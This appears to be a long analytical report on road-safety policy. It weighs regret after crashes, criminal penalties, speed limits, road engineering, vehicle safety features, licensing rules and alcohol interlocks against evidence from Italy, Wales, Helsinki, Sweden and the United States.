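A driver's record can improve after a crash for several reasons other than regret. One is regression to the mean. People are more likely to crash when they are driving unusually badly, perhaps because they are tired, upset or showing off to friends, and their driving tends to return to normal afterwards. Comparing them with the teenagers who had no collision doesn't fully rule this out, because O'Brien and colleagues did not select those teenagers at a time when they were driving unusually badly.

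A crash also changes how much and where people drive. Injured people may stay at home, and parents may forbid a teenager to drive at night or with friends. Counting manoeuvres per mile corrects for driving less, but not for driving on easier roads at quieter times. Fewer miles mean fewer deaths, but the survivors in Rajalin and Summala's study reduced their driving most when they were badly hurt, which suggests that injury was at least part of the reason they drove less.

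Comparing drivers who have crashed with drivers who haven't creates the opposite problem, because it can hide an improvement. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, found that people who had crashed in the previous two years were more likely to speed or text at the wheel. Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Involved in Crashes Engage in Risky Road Behaviors, AAA Finds* (2020) concluded that crashing had not changed their behaviour. But speeding and texting cause crashes, so these people probably drove worse than others beforehand. They could have improved a good deal and still be worse than average. O'Brien's teenagers fit this explanation, since those who later crashed already had higher rates of harsh manoeuvres.

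Even a real change in driving after a crash may come more from fright than from regret. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used data from a phone app to study drivers after near-misses, when there was no injury or death to regret. The drivers still became more cautious: they drove about 13 km less, used motorways 43% less and used their phones less in the car. So some of the caution that follows a crash would probably appear even in a driver who felt no regret.

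The drivers who most need to change may be the least likely to do so. In *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers*, Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014) divided teenage drivers into groups with high, moderate and low rates of crashes and near-crashes. Over 18 months, the rate fell only in the moderate group. The high-risk group's rate stayed high throughout, even though its drivers had the most crashes and near-crashes to learn from.

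### Few drivers kill twice

If regret worked perfectly, so that no driver who had killed someone was ever involved in another fatal crash, the number of lives saved would depend on how many fatal crashes involve a driver who has killed before.

Italian police report about 1,100 people a year for road homicide. If each of them drove for another 25 years, about 27,500 (0.07%) of the country's 39.1 million licence holders would have killed someone. If these drivers were as dangerous as the average driver, they would account for about two road deaths a year, or 0.07% of the total. If they were ten times as dangerous, they would account for about 20, or 0.7%.

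Both the 25 years and the tenfold risk are assumptions, and probably generous ones. Some of these drivers lose their licences or give up driving. A past crash also only weakly predicts the next one. In *Bus driver accident record; stability over time, exposure and culpability*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2019) found only weak correlations between the numbers of crashes that bus drivers had in different short periods, although longer periods gave stronger ones. But Italy had about twice as many road deaths a day in 2003 as in 2016, so more of today's drivers may have killed someone than the current rate implies. If there were twice as many such drivers, perfect learning could save at most about 40 lives a year, or 1.4% of deaths.

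The learning researchers have observed is far from perfect. O'Brien's teenagers cut their harsh manoeuvres by a third for two months. If the 1,100 drivers each cut their risk by as much for as long, Italy would avoid about one death every 22 years, even assuming they start out ten times as dangerous as everyone else.

Far more drivers learn from crashes that kill nobody than from fatal ones. Italy had about 490 injury crashes a day in 2016, which would involve roughly 300,000 drivers a year if the average crash involved 1.7 of them. If these drivers would otherwise have average risk, cutting it by a third for two months would save only about one life a year. If the improvement lasted 25 years instead, nearly a fifth of all drivers would be driving more safely at any time, and about 180 fewer people would die each year. But the evidence so far suggests that much of the improvement fades within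 months.

Anticipated regret can also affect many more drivers than regret after a crash. If it made every Italian driver 1% less likely to be in a fatal crash, it would prevent about 29 deaths a year, more than perfect learning would prevent among 27,500 drivers who were ten times as dangerous as average. The objection that a driverless car can't feel regret therefore depends much more on how the prospect of regret affects people's driving before they hurt anyone than on what they learn afterwards.

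### Expecting to feel regret

Regret deters a driver who weighs up the consequences of each trip much as a prison sentence does, but it doesn't require a conviction. In the earlier Italian example, the threat of a three-year sentence was equivalent to an expected five seconds or so in prison per speeding trip. Regret ten times as bad as that sentence would add the equivalent of about 47 seconds. This would give the driver a much stronger reason to slow down, but speeding saves nearly two minutes on an average journey, which would still outweigh the sentence and regret combined unless the driver minds a minute in prison more than twice as much as a minute at the wheel.

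Few people do such sums. A vivid picture of a dead child may slow a driver down however unlikely such a death is, and the THINK! campaign relies on that. The picture could even influence drivers who care little about strangers, because they might still dread being responsible for a death. Wojtowicz describes a similar case, in which a rifleman in a firing squad believes that the convict deserved to die and still regrets having been the one to kill him.

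Psychologists have mostly studied anticipated regret as an addition to the *theory of planned behaviour*. As Fylan, Hempel and colleagues (2006), in *Effective Interventions for Speeding Motorists*, explain it, the theory holds that what people do depends on what they intend to do and how much control they think they have. Intention in turn depends on three things: a person's attitude to the behaviour, what they believe people important to them would think of it, and how easy they expect it to be. Researchers measure each with a questionnaire and estimate how much weight it carries. With anticipated regret included, the equation becomes

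intention = w₁(attitude) + w₂(others' approval) + w₃(perceived control) + w₄(anticipated regret).

If w₄ differs clearly from zero, regret helps to predict intentions even among people who give the same answers to the other questions. In 1995 Parker, Manstead and Stradling found that regret improved predictions of whether drivers intended to break traffic rules.

The same three psychologists then made four short videos to try to change what drivers thought about speeding. Three were based on the main parts of the theory and one on anticipated regret. Two of the four significantly changed viewers' beliefs, so at least one of the successful videos was not the one about regret. Viewers' general attitudes to speeding also changed. These results are also based on answers to questions, and people can come to disapprove of speeding without driving any slower.

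### From intentions to speeds

Two later studies compared questionnaire answers with measured speeds. One used a driving simulator, and the other used roadside cameras without the drivers' knowledge.

| | Simulator (83 people) | Roadside cameras (303 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in intentions explained | 82% | 76% |
| Did anticipated regret help to predict intentions? | Yes | Yes |
| Variation in speed explained | 35% | 17% |
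| Did anticipated regret help to predict speed directly? | No | No |
| Significant predictors of speed | Intentions, perceived control, moral norms, previous accidents | Intentions, moral norms |

Although regret had no direct link to speed, it could still slow drivers down by strengthening their intention to keep to the limit. But on real roads, intentions and the other measures together explained only about a sixth of the differences in speed, so a change in intention may have little effect on how fast someone drives.

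Even the link between regret and intentions may not be causal. People who enjoy speeding and plan to continue are likely to say they wouldn't regret it, in which case the intention shapes the answer about regret. People also like to give consistent answers, which can make regret and intention seem more closely related than they are when the same form asks about both. Moral norms, meaning a person's own sense that speeding is wrong, predicted speed directly in both studies. This fits Andenaes's view of the law's moral influence, but it is also only a correlation.

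A driver can also regret speeding without thinking about killing anyone. Nearly everyone would expect to feel terrible after causing a death, so that expectation can't explain much of the difference between fast and slow drivers. Drivers probably differ more in whether they believe their own driving could cause one. A campaign that shows how dreadful it is to kill someone may therefore add little to what drivers already know, unless it also persuades them that it could happen to them.

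### Who responds to warnings

Fylan and colleagues caution that a strong predictor of behaviour is not necessarily easy to change. Their review for the British government also suggests that warnings about risk may help to hold down the speeds of ordinary drivers but have little effect on the worst offenders, who may value the thrill and their friends' admiration more than they fear the consequences. Warnings are also unlikely to have much effect on people who speed because they have misread the limit or stopped paying attention.

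The review found that threatening or shocking material works better when it comes with advice on how to drive more safely. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, a 2026 randomised trial that recorded 160,095 trips, also suggests that information alone may not be enough. Teenagers who received feedback on their driving had 106.3 risky events per 1,000 miles, compared with 101.3 in the control group. When their parents also received training in how to talk to them about it, the rate was 77.7, about 23% below the control group's.

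The trial did not test regret, and parents may have influenced their children through rules, praise or the threat of losing the car. But its method suits the question better than questionnaires do. Researchers could randomly assign drivers to watch a film about killing someone while driving or an equally engaging film about something else. They could then record the drivers' speeds for several months, because a driver who slows down after a frightening film may return to their usual speed by the following week.

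## Roads, vehicles and speed limits: how many deaths they prevent

Penalties and regret save lives only if they change how people drive. Crash barriers and fastened seat belts work even if people drive no differently. Speed limits fall in between, because drivers have to obey them, but when they do, the mistakes they still make do less harm.

### Speed and energy

A moving car has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. Because the speed is squared, a car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h. Braking turns this energy into heat. If the car hits something before it stops, the car and whatever it hits absorb the rest.

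Suppose a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of a car. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second.

| Speed before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed at the pedestrian | Pedestrian's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | stopped | none |
| 40 km/h | 16.7 m | 25.5 m | 37 km/h | about 3% |
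| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 34.6 m | 50 km/h | about 8% |

All three drivers are equally alert. The one travelling at 30 km/h stops just in time, but the one at 50 km/h reaches the pedestrian before braking.

The risks in the last column come from a formula that Rosén and Sander fitted in 2009 to German records of adults hit by the fronts of cars. If v is the impact speed in km/h,

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)).

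The German formula puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 1.5% when hit at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 57% at 80. Tefft's 2013 study of American crashes put the risk much higher, at 10% at 39 km/h and 50% at 65. Differences in vehicles, medical care and which crashes are recorded probably explain much of the gap. Researchers agree more closely that the risk rises steeply with speed. Helsinki's officials estimate that a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h is half as likely to die as one hit at 40, according to Fakti's *Helsinki records no road deaths last year* (2025), and the German formula gives a slightly bigger difference.

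### The power model

Traffic engineers usually estimate the effect of slower traffic with the *power model*, which Nilsson (2004) set out in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)ⁿ

Nilsson used the laws of physics to propose an exponent n of 4 for fatal crashes and 2 for injury crashes. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) tested the model on 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) pooled newer studies and found that modern cars had not made speed less important. Its best estimates of n were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes.

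If the average speed on a road falls by 5%, deaths should fall by about 25% (0.95^5.5 ≈ 0.75) and injury crashes by 18%. With Nilsson's original exponent of 4, fatal crashes would fall by 19%.

Another formula fits the data about as well. It multiplies deaths by e^(0.08 × change in km/h), so the effect depends on the change in km/h rather than the percentage change. A 5% cut in average speed would then reduce deaths by 27% where cars average 80 km/h and by 18% where they average 50 km/h.

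Elvik and colleagues left out road humps and other physical changes, which can prevent crashes in ways unrelated to speed, and used only changes in speed limits or enforcement. The last column here applies the exponent of 5.5 to some of those changes.

| Change in speed limit (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) | Change in deaths | Power model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 60 to 50 | 55.8 to 52.0 | −37% | −32% |
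| Norway, 80 to 70 | 75.3 to 71.2 | −29% | −27% |
| Norway, 90 to 80 | 85.1 to 82.2 | −22% | −17% |
| Hungary, 80 to 90 | 78.0 to 80.1 | +13% | +16% |
| One Turkish road, 100 to 110 | 102.0 to 105.3 | +35% | +19% |

These results helped to determine the exponent, so the agreement is not an independent test. The exponent is also fairly uncertain, because Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths. At the highest speeds, the data implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. They rightly found this implausible and based the 5.5 on roads with average speeds of 95 km/h or less. A simpler weighted average of all the estimates gave 4.4.

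Even so, the effects the model predicts are very large compared with those of heavier sentences. Italy had 2,868 road deaths in 2025. If traffic across the country slowed by 5%, about 700 fewer people would die each year, or about 530 fewer with an exponent of 4. The studies of Italy's road homicide law do not rule out a lasting reduction in deaths of perhaps 3%. Slowing traffic that averages 60 km/h by only about 0.3 km/h would save as many lives.

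Slowing a whole country's traffic by 5% is harder than it looks. When South Australia and Norway cut speed limits by 10 km/h, average speeds fell by only 3 or 4 km/h.

### Roundabouts and barriers

At a crossroads, a driver who misses a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed. A roundabout forces drivers to slow down and makes most collisions glancing ones. Persaud, Retting and colleagues (2001) compared crashes before and after engineers converted 23 American junctions to roundabouts. They adjusted for regression to the mean, because engineers often rebuild a junction after a few unusually bad years. Total crashes fell by about 40% and injury crashes by about 80%. Crashes that killed or disabled someone fell by an estimated 90%, though such crashes were few.

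Elvik's 2017 pooled analysis of roundabout studies gives smaller reductions of about 65% in fatal crashes and 40% in injury crashes. But in Flanders, Daniels and colleagues found that injury crashes involving cyclists rose by about 27% at junctions converted to roundabouts.

Barriers between opposing lanes prevent head-on collisions, even when a driver falls asleep or looks at a phone. Since 1998 Sweden has converted many wide rural roads to a "2+1" layout, with a steel cable down the middle and an overtaking lane that switches from one side to the other. Carlsson (2009) found that deaths on these roads fell by about three quarters. Vadeby (2016) estimated that on narrower roads the number of people killed or seriously injured halved. Injury crashes fell by only about a fifth, because drivers who drift across the road still hit the cable, which is much less likely to kill them than an oncoming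 lorry.

### Safer vehicles

The effect of seat belts is hard to measure because people who wear them also tend to drive more carefully. In the 1980s Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, avoided this problem by comparing drivers and front passengers in the same fatal crashes. If passengers die as often as drivers when neither wears a belt, but twice as often when only the driver does, the belt has halved the driver's risk. NHTSA estimates that belts reduce the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats of cars, which is close to Evans's estimate. It calculated that belts saved nearly 15,000 lives in the United States in 2017.

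Electronic stability control prevents some crashes by braking individual wheels when a car starts to skid, to bring it back into line. Farmer (2010) compared American cars that had the system with earlier versions of the same models that lacked it, and estimated that it reduced a car's risk of being in a fatal crash by 33%. The reduction was 20% for crashes with other vehicles and 49% for single-vehicle crashes, which often leave nobody to prosecute.

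Automatic emergency braking with pedestrian detection uses cameras or radar to stop a car when the driver hasn't reacted. Cicchino (2022) compared police-reported crash rates for American vehicles with and without it, and found that vehicles with it hit pedestrians at a rate about 27% lower. But there was no sign of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the vehicle was turning. Many American pedestrians die on fast roads in the dark, so the system may prevent a smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

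New vehicle technology also takes a long time to spread to most traffic, whereas a criminal law covers every driver from the day it takes effect. Elvik and Høye estimate that cars with stability control accounted for 1% of the distance driven by car in Norway in 1996 and 86% in 2018.

### Wales's 20 mph limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on streets with street lights from 30 to 20 mph (about 48 to 32 km/h). The share of roads with a 20 mph limit rose from 2% to 37%, according to *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), an analysis by Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service. The analysis groups 20 and 30 mph roads together to compare the same streets before and after the change. It also compares them with the rest of Great Britain, which made no such change.

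| Change in injury collisions, year to mid-2023 to calendar year 2024 | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

Welsh collisions fell by about 19% relative to the same kinds of road in England. The improvement was almost entirely on the roads where the limit changed, so a general cause such as the weather or fuel prices is unlikely. The number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 17%, after adjustment for a change in how one police force classified injuries.

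Most of the benefit has lasted into a second full year. Welsh Government statistics show 1,469 collisions on these roads in 2025, compared with 1,445 in 2024 and 1,886 in 2022. But collisions were already declining before the new limit, so the limit can't explain all of the 22% fall since 2022.

The size of the fall also fits the research on speed. 20's Plenty's *Wales 20mph* (2025), a briefing by a group that campaigns for lower limits, reports an average speed reduction of 2.4 mph (3.9 km/h). Under the version of the model that uses the change in km/h, injury crashes should fall by 21% (e^(−0.06 × 3.9) = 0.79).

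It is too early to tell how many lives the limit has saved. Wales had 96 road deaths in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, and chance could easily move such a total by ten or more. Many of the deaths happen on faster roads that the change didn't affect. If a quarter of the 96 had been on the streets it did affect, the same model would predict six or seven fewer deaths a year, too few to see in the totals. The Welsh Government plans to publish its final evaluation in 2029.

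### Helsinki's year without a road death

Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, had no traffic deaths in the 12 months to July 2025, according to *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025). Motor1's *This city went a year without a traffic death* reports that more than half of the city's streets now have a 30 km/h limit, down from 50 km/h fifty years ago.

A year with no road deaths involves some luck, since a city that averaged three a year would have none in about one year in 20. Helsinki's longer record is better evidence. In *Speed management in Helsinki*, Pasanen describes a large fall in yearly deaths between the early 1970s and 2003, while the distance people drove doubled. He calls speed management the most important single factor. He reached that conclusion by ruling out the effects of other changes, which is hard to do over 30 years, and he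 worked for the city's planning department.

The transport authority has also compared streets within Helsinki, and Transport for London's case study *Achieving Vision Zero* reports the results. In 2004 the city lowered the limit on many streets. Between 1998–2003 and 2005–09, injury collisions fell by 9% on those streets compared with streets where the limit stayed the same. Where the limit went from 40 to 30 km/h, 19% fewer pedestrians and 34% fewer vehicle occupants were injured. On inner-city streets lowered to 30 km/h, pedestrian injuries fell by 31%. The city lowered limits again in 2019, and injury collisions then fell by 29%, but the authority warns that the pandemic and new ways of collecting the statistics probably contributed.

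Speed limits were only part of Helsinki's programme. The city has 60 fixed speed cameras on streets with limits of 40 km/h or more and uses physical measures to slow traffic on streets with lower limits. It also improved walking and cycling routes, and its good public transport keeps some people out of cars.

South Korea lowered its city speed limits nationwide in April 2021, usually to 50 km/h on main roads and 30 km/h on side streets. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Impact of lowering the maximum speed limit of city roads*, found that the number of pedestrians treated in emergency departments after traffic accidents in seven large cities fell by 43%, from 17,105 to 9,737. That is far more than slower traffic could plausibly explain. The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic had changed how much people walked and drove. The fall was smaller among old people and the severely injured, who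 are the most likely to die.

Speed limit signs alone may achieve little. Northern Ireland's infrastructure department argued in 2010 that 20 mph zones could cut collisions by around 60%, according to *The tales of two cities*, a study of how Edinburgh and Belfast used evidence. But such zones usually had humps or other physical changes. Belfast relied mainly on signs when it introduced 20 mph limits in its centre in 2016. Hunter and colleagues (2022) found that after three years average speeds there were only 0.8 mph lower and collisions had fallen by 15%, a change that was not statistically significant.

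Physical changes look more promising in *A scalable model for child road safety in low- and middle-income countries*, a study of school zones in Vietnam where a project improved the roads and lowered speeds. The paper reports that pupils' crash rate fell by 53%, from 5.49 to 2.58 per 1,000 pupils per month. Its counts imply that crashes inside the zones almost disappeared, but the rate elsewhere also fell by about 29%, so something besides the project was probably reducing crashes too. The survey also relied on pupils' memories and covered three schools at first but ten at the end.

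### Who drives what

Governments can also keep risky drivers out of the situations in which they do most harm. Since 2011 Italy has barred people in their first year with a licence from driving cars with more than 70 kilowatts of power, or more than 55 kilowatts per tonne. Balia, Brau and Nieddu (2021), in *Depowering Risk*, matched police records of injury crashes from 2006 to 2016 with the national register of licences. They compared age groups affected by the rule with slightly older groups licensed too early for it to apply.

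Italy's limit on car power led young drivers to cause 13% fewer injury crashes per licence holder. Crashes per head of population fell by 18%, partly because fewer young people got a licence. At about the same time, Italy also made its written driving test harder and banned new drivers from driving after drinking any alcohol. The whole reduction came from cars above the power limit, which suggests that the limit was responsible, because neither of the other reforms singled out those cars. Crashes in less powerful cars rose, presumably because some reckless drivers had switched to them, but the rise was smaller than the fall in crashes in more powerful cars.

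The law made people drive more safely without anyone having to catch them speeding. Speeding crashes made up about a quarter of teenage drivers' crashes but accounted for 44% of the reduction. The effect outlasted the first year, and Balia and colleagues suggest that this was because drivers had formed better habits or kept the smaller cars they had bought.

Notrica, Sayrs and colleagues, in *The impact of state laws on motor vehicle fatality rates, 1999–2015*, compared many kinds of traffic law using death rates in all 50 American states over 17 years. Lower alcohol limits were associated with lower death rates in every age group. Seat-belt laws and laws allowing red-light cameras were associated with lower rates in every group except people over 65, as was automatic licence suspension in every group over 20. Heavier penalties for aggravated drunk driving showed no association with deaths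 at any age, and neither did compulsory alcohol education, laws requiring breath-test ignition locks or laws allowing speed cameras.

This ranking is useful, but its effect sizes are not believable. Notrica and colleagues graded belt laws from 0 to 5, and their model, taken literally, implies that moving from no law to the strictest one would cut deaths among people aged 21 to 55 by about 70%. Belts could not achieve that even if the law persuaded everyone to wear one. They also made 128 separate estimates, about six of which would look significant by chance. A law that allows speed cameras may lead to hundreds of them or to none, so the lack of an association with such laws is weak evidence about the effect of cameras, which did reduce crashes in Italy.

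### The Safe System and Vision Zero

Many governments now combine these measures in an approach they call a *Safe System*, designing roads, vehicles and speeds so that ordinary human mistakes do not kill people. Sweden's parliament adopted the best-known version, *Vision Zero*, in 1997, with the aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. *What does success look like with a Vision Zero approach?* (2026), by the Canadian campaign group Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax, stresses that the goal is not to end all collisions, since people will always make mistakes.

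Designers start from the force that a human body can survive and work back to a speed. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Narelle Haworth proposed these limits in 1999:

| Possible collision | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Two cars, side impact | 50 km/h |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h |
| No side or head-on impact possible | 100 km/h or more |

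If a rural road has a limit of 90 km/h and no barrier between opposing lanes, the authority must lower the limit or build one. Drivers still have to obey the law, but the people who run the roads share responsibility for deaths. The Week's *Helsinki's year of zero road fatalities* quotes a statement that, after a crash, "it is up to authorities to ensure that it does not happen ...". A prosecutor who looks only for the driver's fault might never ask whether the speed limit or the lack of a barrier made a moment's inattention fatal.

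Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997 and about 200 in 2025, a fall of 63%. Deaths in Great Britain fell by 57% over the same period, from 3,599 to 1,538, without a national Vision Zero law. Norway matched Sweden's rate of 19 deaths per million people in 2025, according to Daily Baltic, and Denmark and Switzerland had 24. Britain and Sweden introduced many of the same safety measures, so their similar progress is consistent with those measures working. It is much weaker evidence that adopting Vision Zero makes a difference in itself.

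Some places have adopted the Vision Zero name with little result. Los Angeles announced in 2015 that it would end traffic deaths by 2025, yet more than 300 people died on its streets in both 2022 and 2023, far more than in 2015. Such failures suggest that setting a target is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of barriers or lower speeds in places that introduced them.

A lower speed limit can prevent deaths without eliminating them. Brussels has had a general 30 km/h limit since 2021, according to New Mobility News' *Helsinki sees zero traffic fatalities thanks to 30 km/h speed limit* (2025), and The Brussels Times reported ten road deaths there in 2024. In a region of about 1.25 million people, that is roughly 8 deaths per million, less than a fifth of the EU average. Large cities usually have low death rates because traffic is slow, so a fair test of the limit would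 compare Brussels before and after its introduction.

### Whether safer cars make people drive worse

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety equipment by taking more risks. A seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, so under Becker's model the driver should drive a little faster. Peltzman concluded that American safety standards had saved vehicle occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more crashes, leaving total deaths about the same.

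This response would have to be large to cancel the benefit of seat belts. If a belt cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 45%, to 0.55 of what it was, a belted driver would have to have 1/0.55 = 1.82 times as many equally severe crashes, an increase of 82%. Pedestrians gain nothing from the driver's belt, so even a small increase in speed leaves them worse off.

Drivers sometimes take more risks when their cars are safer, as Peltzman expected. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that taxis with anti-lock brakes took corners harder and had about as many crashes as those without. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn to rely on them. Belts and roadside barriers don't change how a car handles, so they give drivers less reason to adjust.

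Cohen and Einav (2003) tested Peltzman's theory on American belt laws by comparing states that introduced them in different years. More belt use reduced deaths among people in vehicles, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Peltzman's effect therefore seems real for some equipment but too weak to cancel the benefit of belts. Speed limits avoid the problem, at least while drivers obey them, because they reduce risk by stopping drivers from going faster.

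### When a measure needs the police

Unlike a speed limit sign, a roundabout slows drivers whether or not anyone is watching. *Geographic determinants of goods vehicle speeding in British cities*, a study of satellite tracking data, found that goods vehicles were speeding about four times as often on 20 mph roads as on 30 mph roads, after adjustment for street layout. But a van doing 25 mph on a 20 mph street is less dangerous than one doing 30 mph on a 30 mph street, even though only the first is speeding. The Welsh figures suggest that a limit can prevent many crashes even if many drivers exceed it.

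Belt laws and alcohol limits depend on penalties too. Notrica and colleagues note that a belt law tends to work better if police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, rather than only enforce it after stopping the driver for something else. The benefit of a measure that consists entirely of enforcement can disappear quickly. In León, Mexico, injury collisions fell by 44% when the police stepped up drink-driving checkpoints, according to one of the analyses in *Impact of an enhanced sobriety checkpoints programme and publicity campaign*. They then rose by about 9% a month, which would cancel the reduction in seven months.

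### Comparing the effects

| Measure | Estimated effect | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavier penalties for killing** | | |
| Italy, 2016 | −11%, or no change in deaths per crash | All road deaths, first nine months |
| Chile, 2014 | −21% (−43 to +8) | Deaths in alcohol-related crashes |
| **Penalties and enforcement for conduct** | | |
| Spain, 2007 | −11% (−19 to −3) | Male drivers killed |
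| Czech Republic, 2006 | −33% for three months, then little or nothing | Deaths per million cars |
| León checkpoints | −11.5% (not significant) | All road deaths in the city |
| **Roads and speed** | | |
| Roundabouts | about −65% | Fatal crashes at converted junctions |
| Swedish 2+1 roads with barriers | about −75% | Deaths on converted roads |
| Average speed 5% lower | −19% to −25% (calculated) | Deaths on the roads affected |
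| Wales's 20 mph limit | about −19% relative to England | Injury collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads |
| **Vehicles and licensing** | | |
| Seat belts | −45% | Risk of death for a front-seat occupant in a crash |
| Stability control | −33% | A car's involvement in fatal crashes |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | −27% | Pedestrian crashes per equipped vehicle |
| Italy's engine-power limit | −13% | Injury crashes per young licence holder |

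The percentage reductions in deaths from changes to roads and vehicles are mostly larger and better established than those from criminal laws, but they apply to different groups of deaths. A roundabout prevents deaths only at its own junction, whereas a criminal law applies across the whole country. If Italy converted junctions that account for 2% of its road deaths, a 65% reduction there would save about 37 people a year, while a law that cut all road deaths by 3% would save about 86. Comparing percentages also favours engineering because authorities build first where crashes are most common, so later roundabouts will probably save fewer lives than early ones.

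Parliament can raise a maximum sentence in a few months at little immediate cost, whereas rebuilding rural roads takes decades and a large budget. But many of the legal reforms stopped working once the publicity died down, which does not happen with a road barrier.

The effects can't simply be added up, because a barrier and stability control can't both be credited with preventing the same death. Some measures also depend on others. Wales's limit would probably slow fewer drivers if nobody received speeding fines, so part of the benefit listed under speed comes from the penalties for conduct.

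## Other effects of prosecuting drivers: removal from the road, flight and accident investigation

Prosecuting drivers can change the number of road deaths even if it deters nobody. It may take a dangerous driver off the road. Fear of prosecution may also lead a driver to flee and leave a victim without help. The police investigation that precedes a prosecution can uncover or miss facts that could help prevent future crashes.

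### Removing drivers who have killed

Prison and licence revocation can both prevent deaths by keeping the driver off the road, an effect called *incapacitation*. Prison does this almost completely while it lasts. Revocation usually lasts longer but works only if the driver obeys it.

Imprisoning drivers or taking away their licences cannot prevent many deaths, because so few drivers kill twice. If every driver reported for road homicide in Italy spent three years in prison, about 3,300 would be in prison at any time. Even if they were ten times as dangerous as the average driver, imprisoning them would prevent only two or three deaths a year. On the same assumption, taking away their licences for 15 years would prevent about 12 deaths a year if none of them drove in that time.

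Drunk drivers are a better target for removal because police catch so many of them before they kill anyone. In 2010 about 7% of the drunk drivers in fatal American crashes had a drink-driving conviction from the previous three years, according to Automotive Fleet. Crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more killed 10,497 people in the United States in 2016. Keeping every convicted drunk driver off the road for three years might have saved perhaps 700 of them, or about 2% of all the country's road deaths. Courts had already suspended many licences when the 7% was measured, and those suspensions probably prevent some deaths as well.

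Saving those 700 lives would require removing a huge number of drivers. American police made about a million drunk-driving arrests in 2016, so removing each arrested driver for three years would keep well over a million people off the road at any time. Most would never have had a serious crash. Among the Washington drivers in Hansen's study, fewer than 1% had a crash that led to an alcohol test in the next four years. Imprisoning 1,000 of them for all four years would have prevented about eight such crashes at most, few of them fatal.

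### Driving while disqualified

Many people continue to drive after losing their licence, including some of the most dangerous drivers. In California, DeYoung, Peck and Helander (1997) estimated that drivers with suspended or revoked licences caused fatal crashes at 3.7 times the rate of licensed drivers, after allowing for how much each group drove.

Taking the car as well as the licence seems to help. In 1995, California began impounding the cars of suspended and unlicensed drivers for 30 days. DeYoung (1999) compared drivers who lost their cars with similar drivers whom police had caught the year before. Over the following year, first offenders whose cars were impounded had about 25% fewer crashes than their comparison group, and repeat offenders had 38% fewer. Impoundment lasted only a month, so most of the improvement probably came from deterrence or from owners who never collected their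 cars.

Slow courts also delay the removal of dangerous drivers from the road. In Britain a driver under investigation for killing someone can often keep driving until the trial. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy*, published in January 2026, proposed powers to suspend the licences of drivers suspected of drink or drug driving, and of those under investigation for the most serious offences that cause death or serious injury. Suspension before trial would remove dangerous drivers sooner, but some of the suspended drivers would turn out to be innocent.

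### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition. The engine won't start if the driver's breath shows more than a set level of alcohol, usually 0.02% to 0.04% in the United States. The offender can still drive to work, but not after drinking, at least in that car.

While an alcohol interlock is fitted, drivers commit about 70% fewer repeat offences than those who only have their licence suspended, according to a brief from the American motoring organisation AAA (2026). There is less agreement about reoffending after the device is removed. Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders* cites French figures in which about 2% of drivers reoffended after an interlock programme, compared with 6% of those who had only lost their licence, though drivers who complete a programme may already have been more willing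 to change.

In *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021) counted drunk drivers in fatal crashes in every American state except California between 2001 and 2019. To allow for changes in traffic, vehicles and speed limits, they compared these with drivers in fatal crashes that involved no drunk driver in the same state and quarter. States that required interlocks for every convicted drunk driver had 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than states with no requirement. The reduction was 9% where the law covered only repeat offenders, and 20% where it also covered first offenders with very high alcohol levels.

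Interlocks can't have caused a 26% fall just by stopping convicted people from driving drunk. If recent offenders make up 7% of drunk drivers in fatal crashes, and interlocks prevent 70% of their drunk driving, the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes should fall by only about 5%, and by less in practice because many offenders never install the device. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the cost and nuisance of an interlock may also deter people with no convictions. That could explain some of the difference, but a deterrent effect of about 20% would be surprisingly large. States that passed strict interlock laws may also have done other things to reduce drunk driving.

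Other estimates are smaller. Kaufman and Wiebe found 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths in states with interlock laws for all offenders, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database. An earlier analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives*, found reductions of 3% for repeat-offender laws and 8% for laws that also covered high-alcohol offenders, though the 3% could be due to chance. AAA's estimate that wider laws would save another 716 American lives a year is therefore probably too high.

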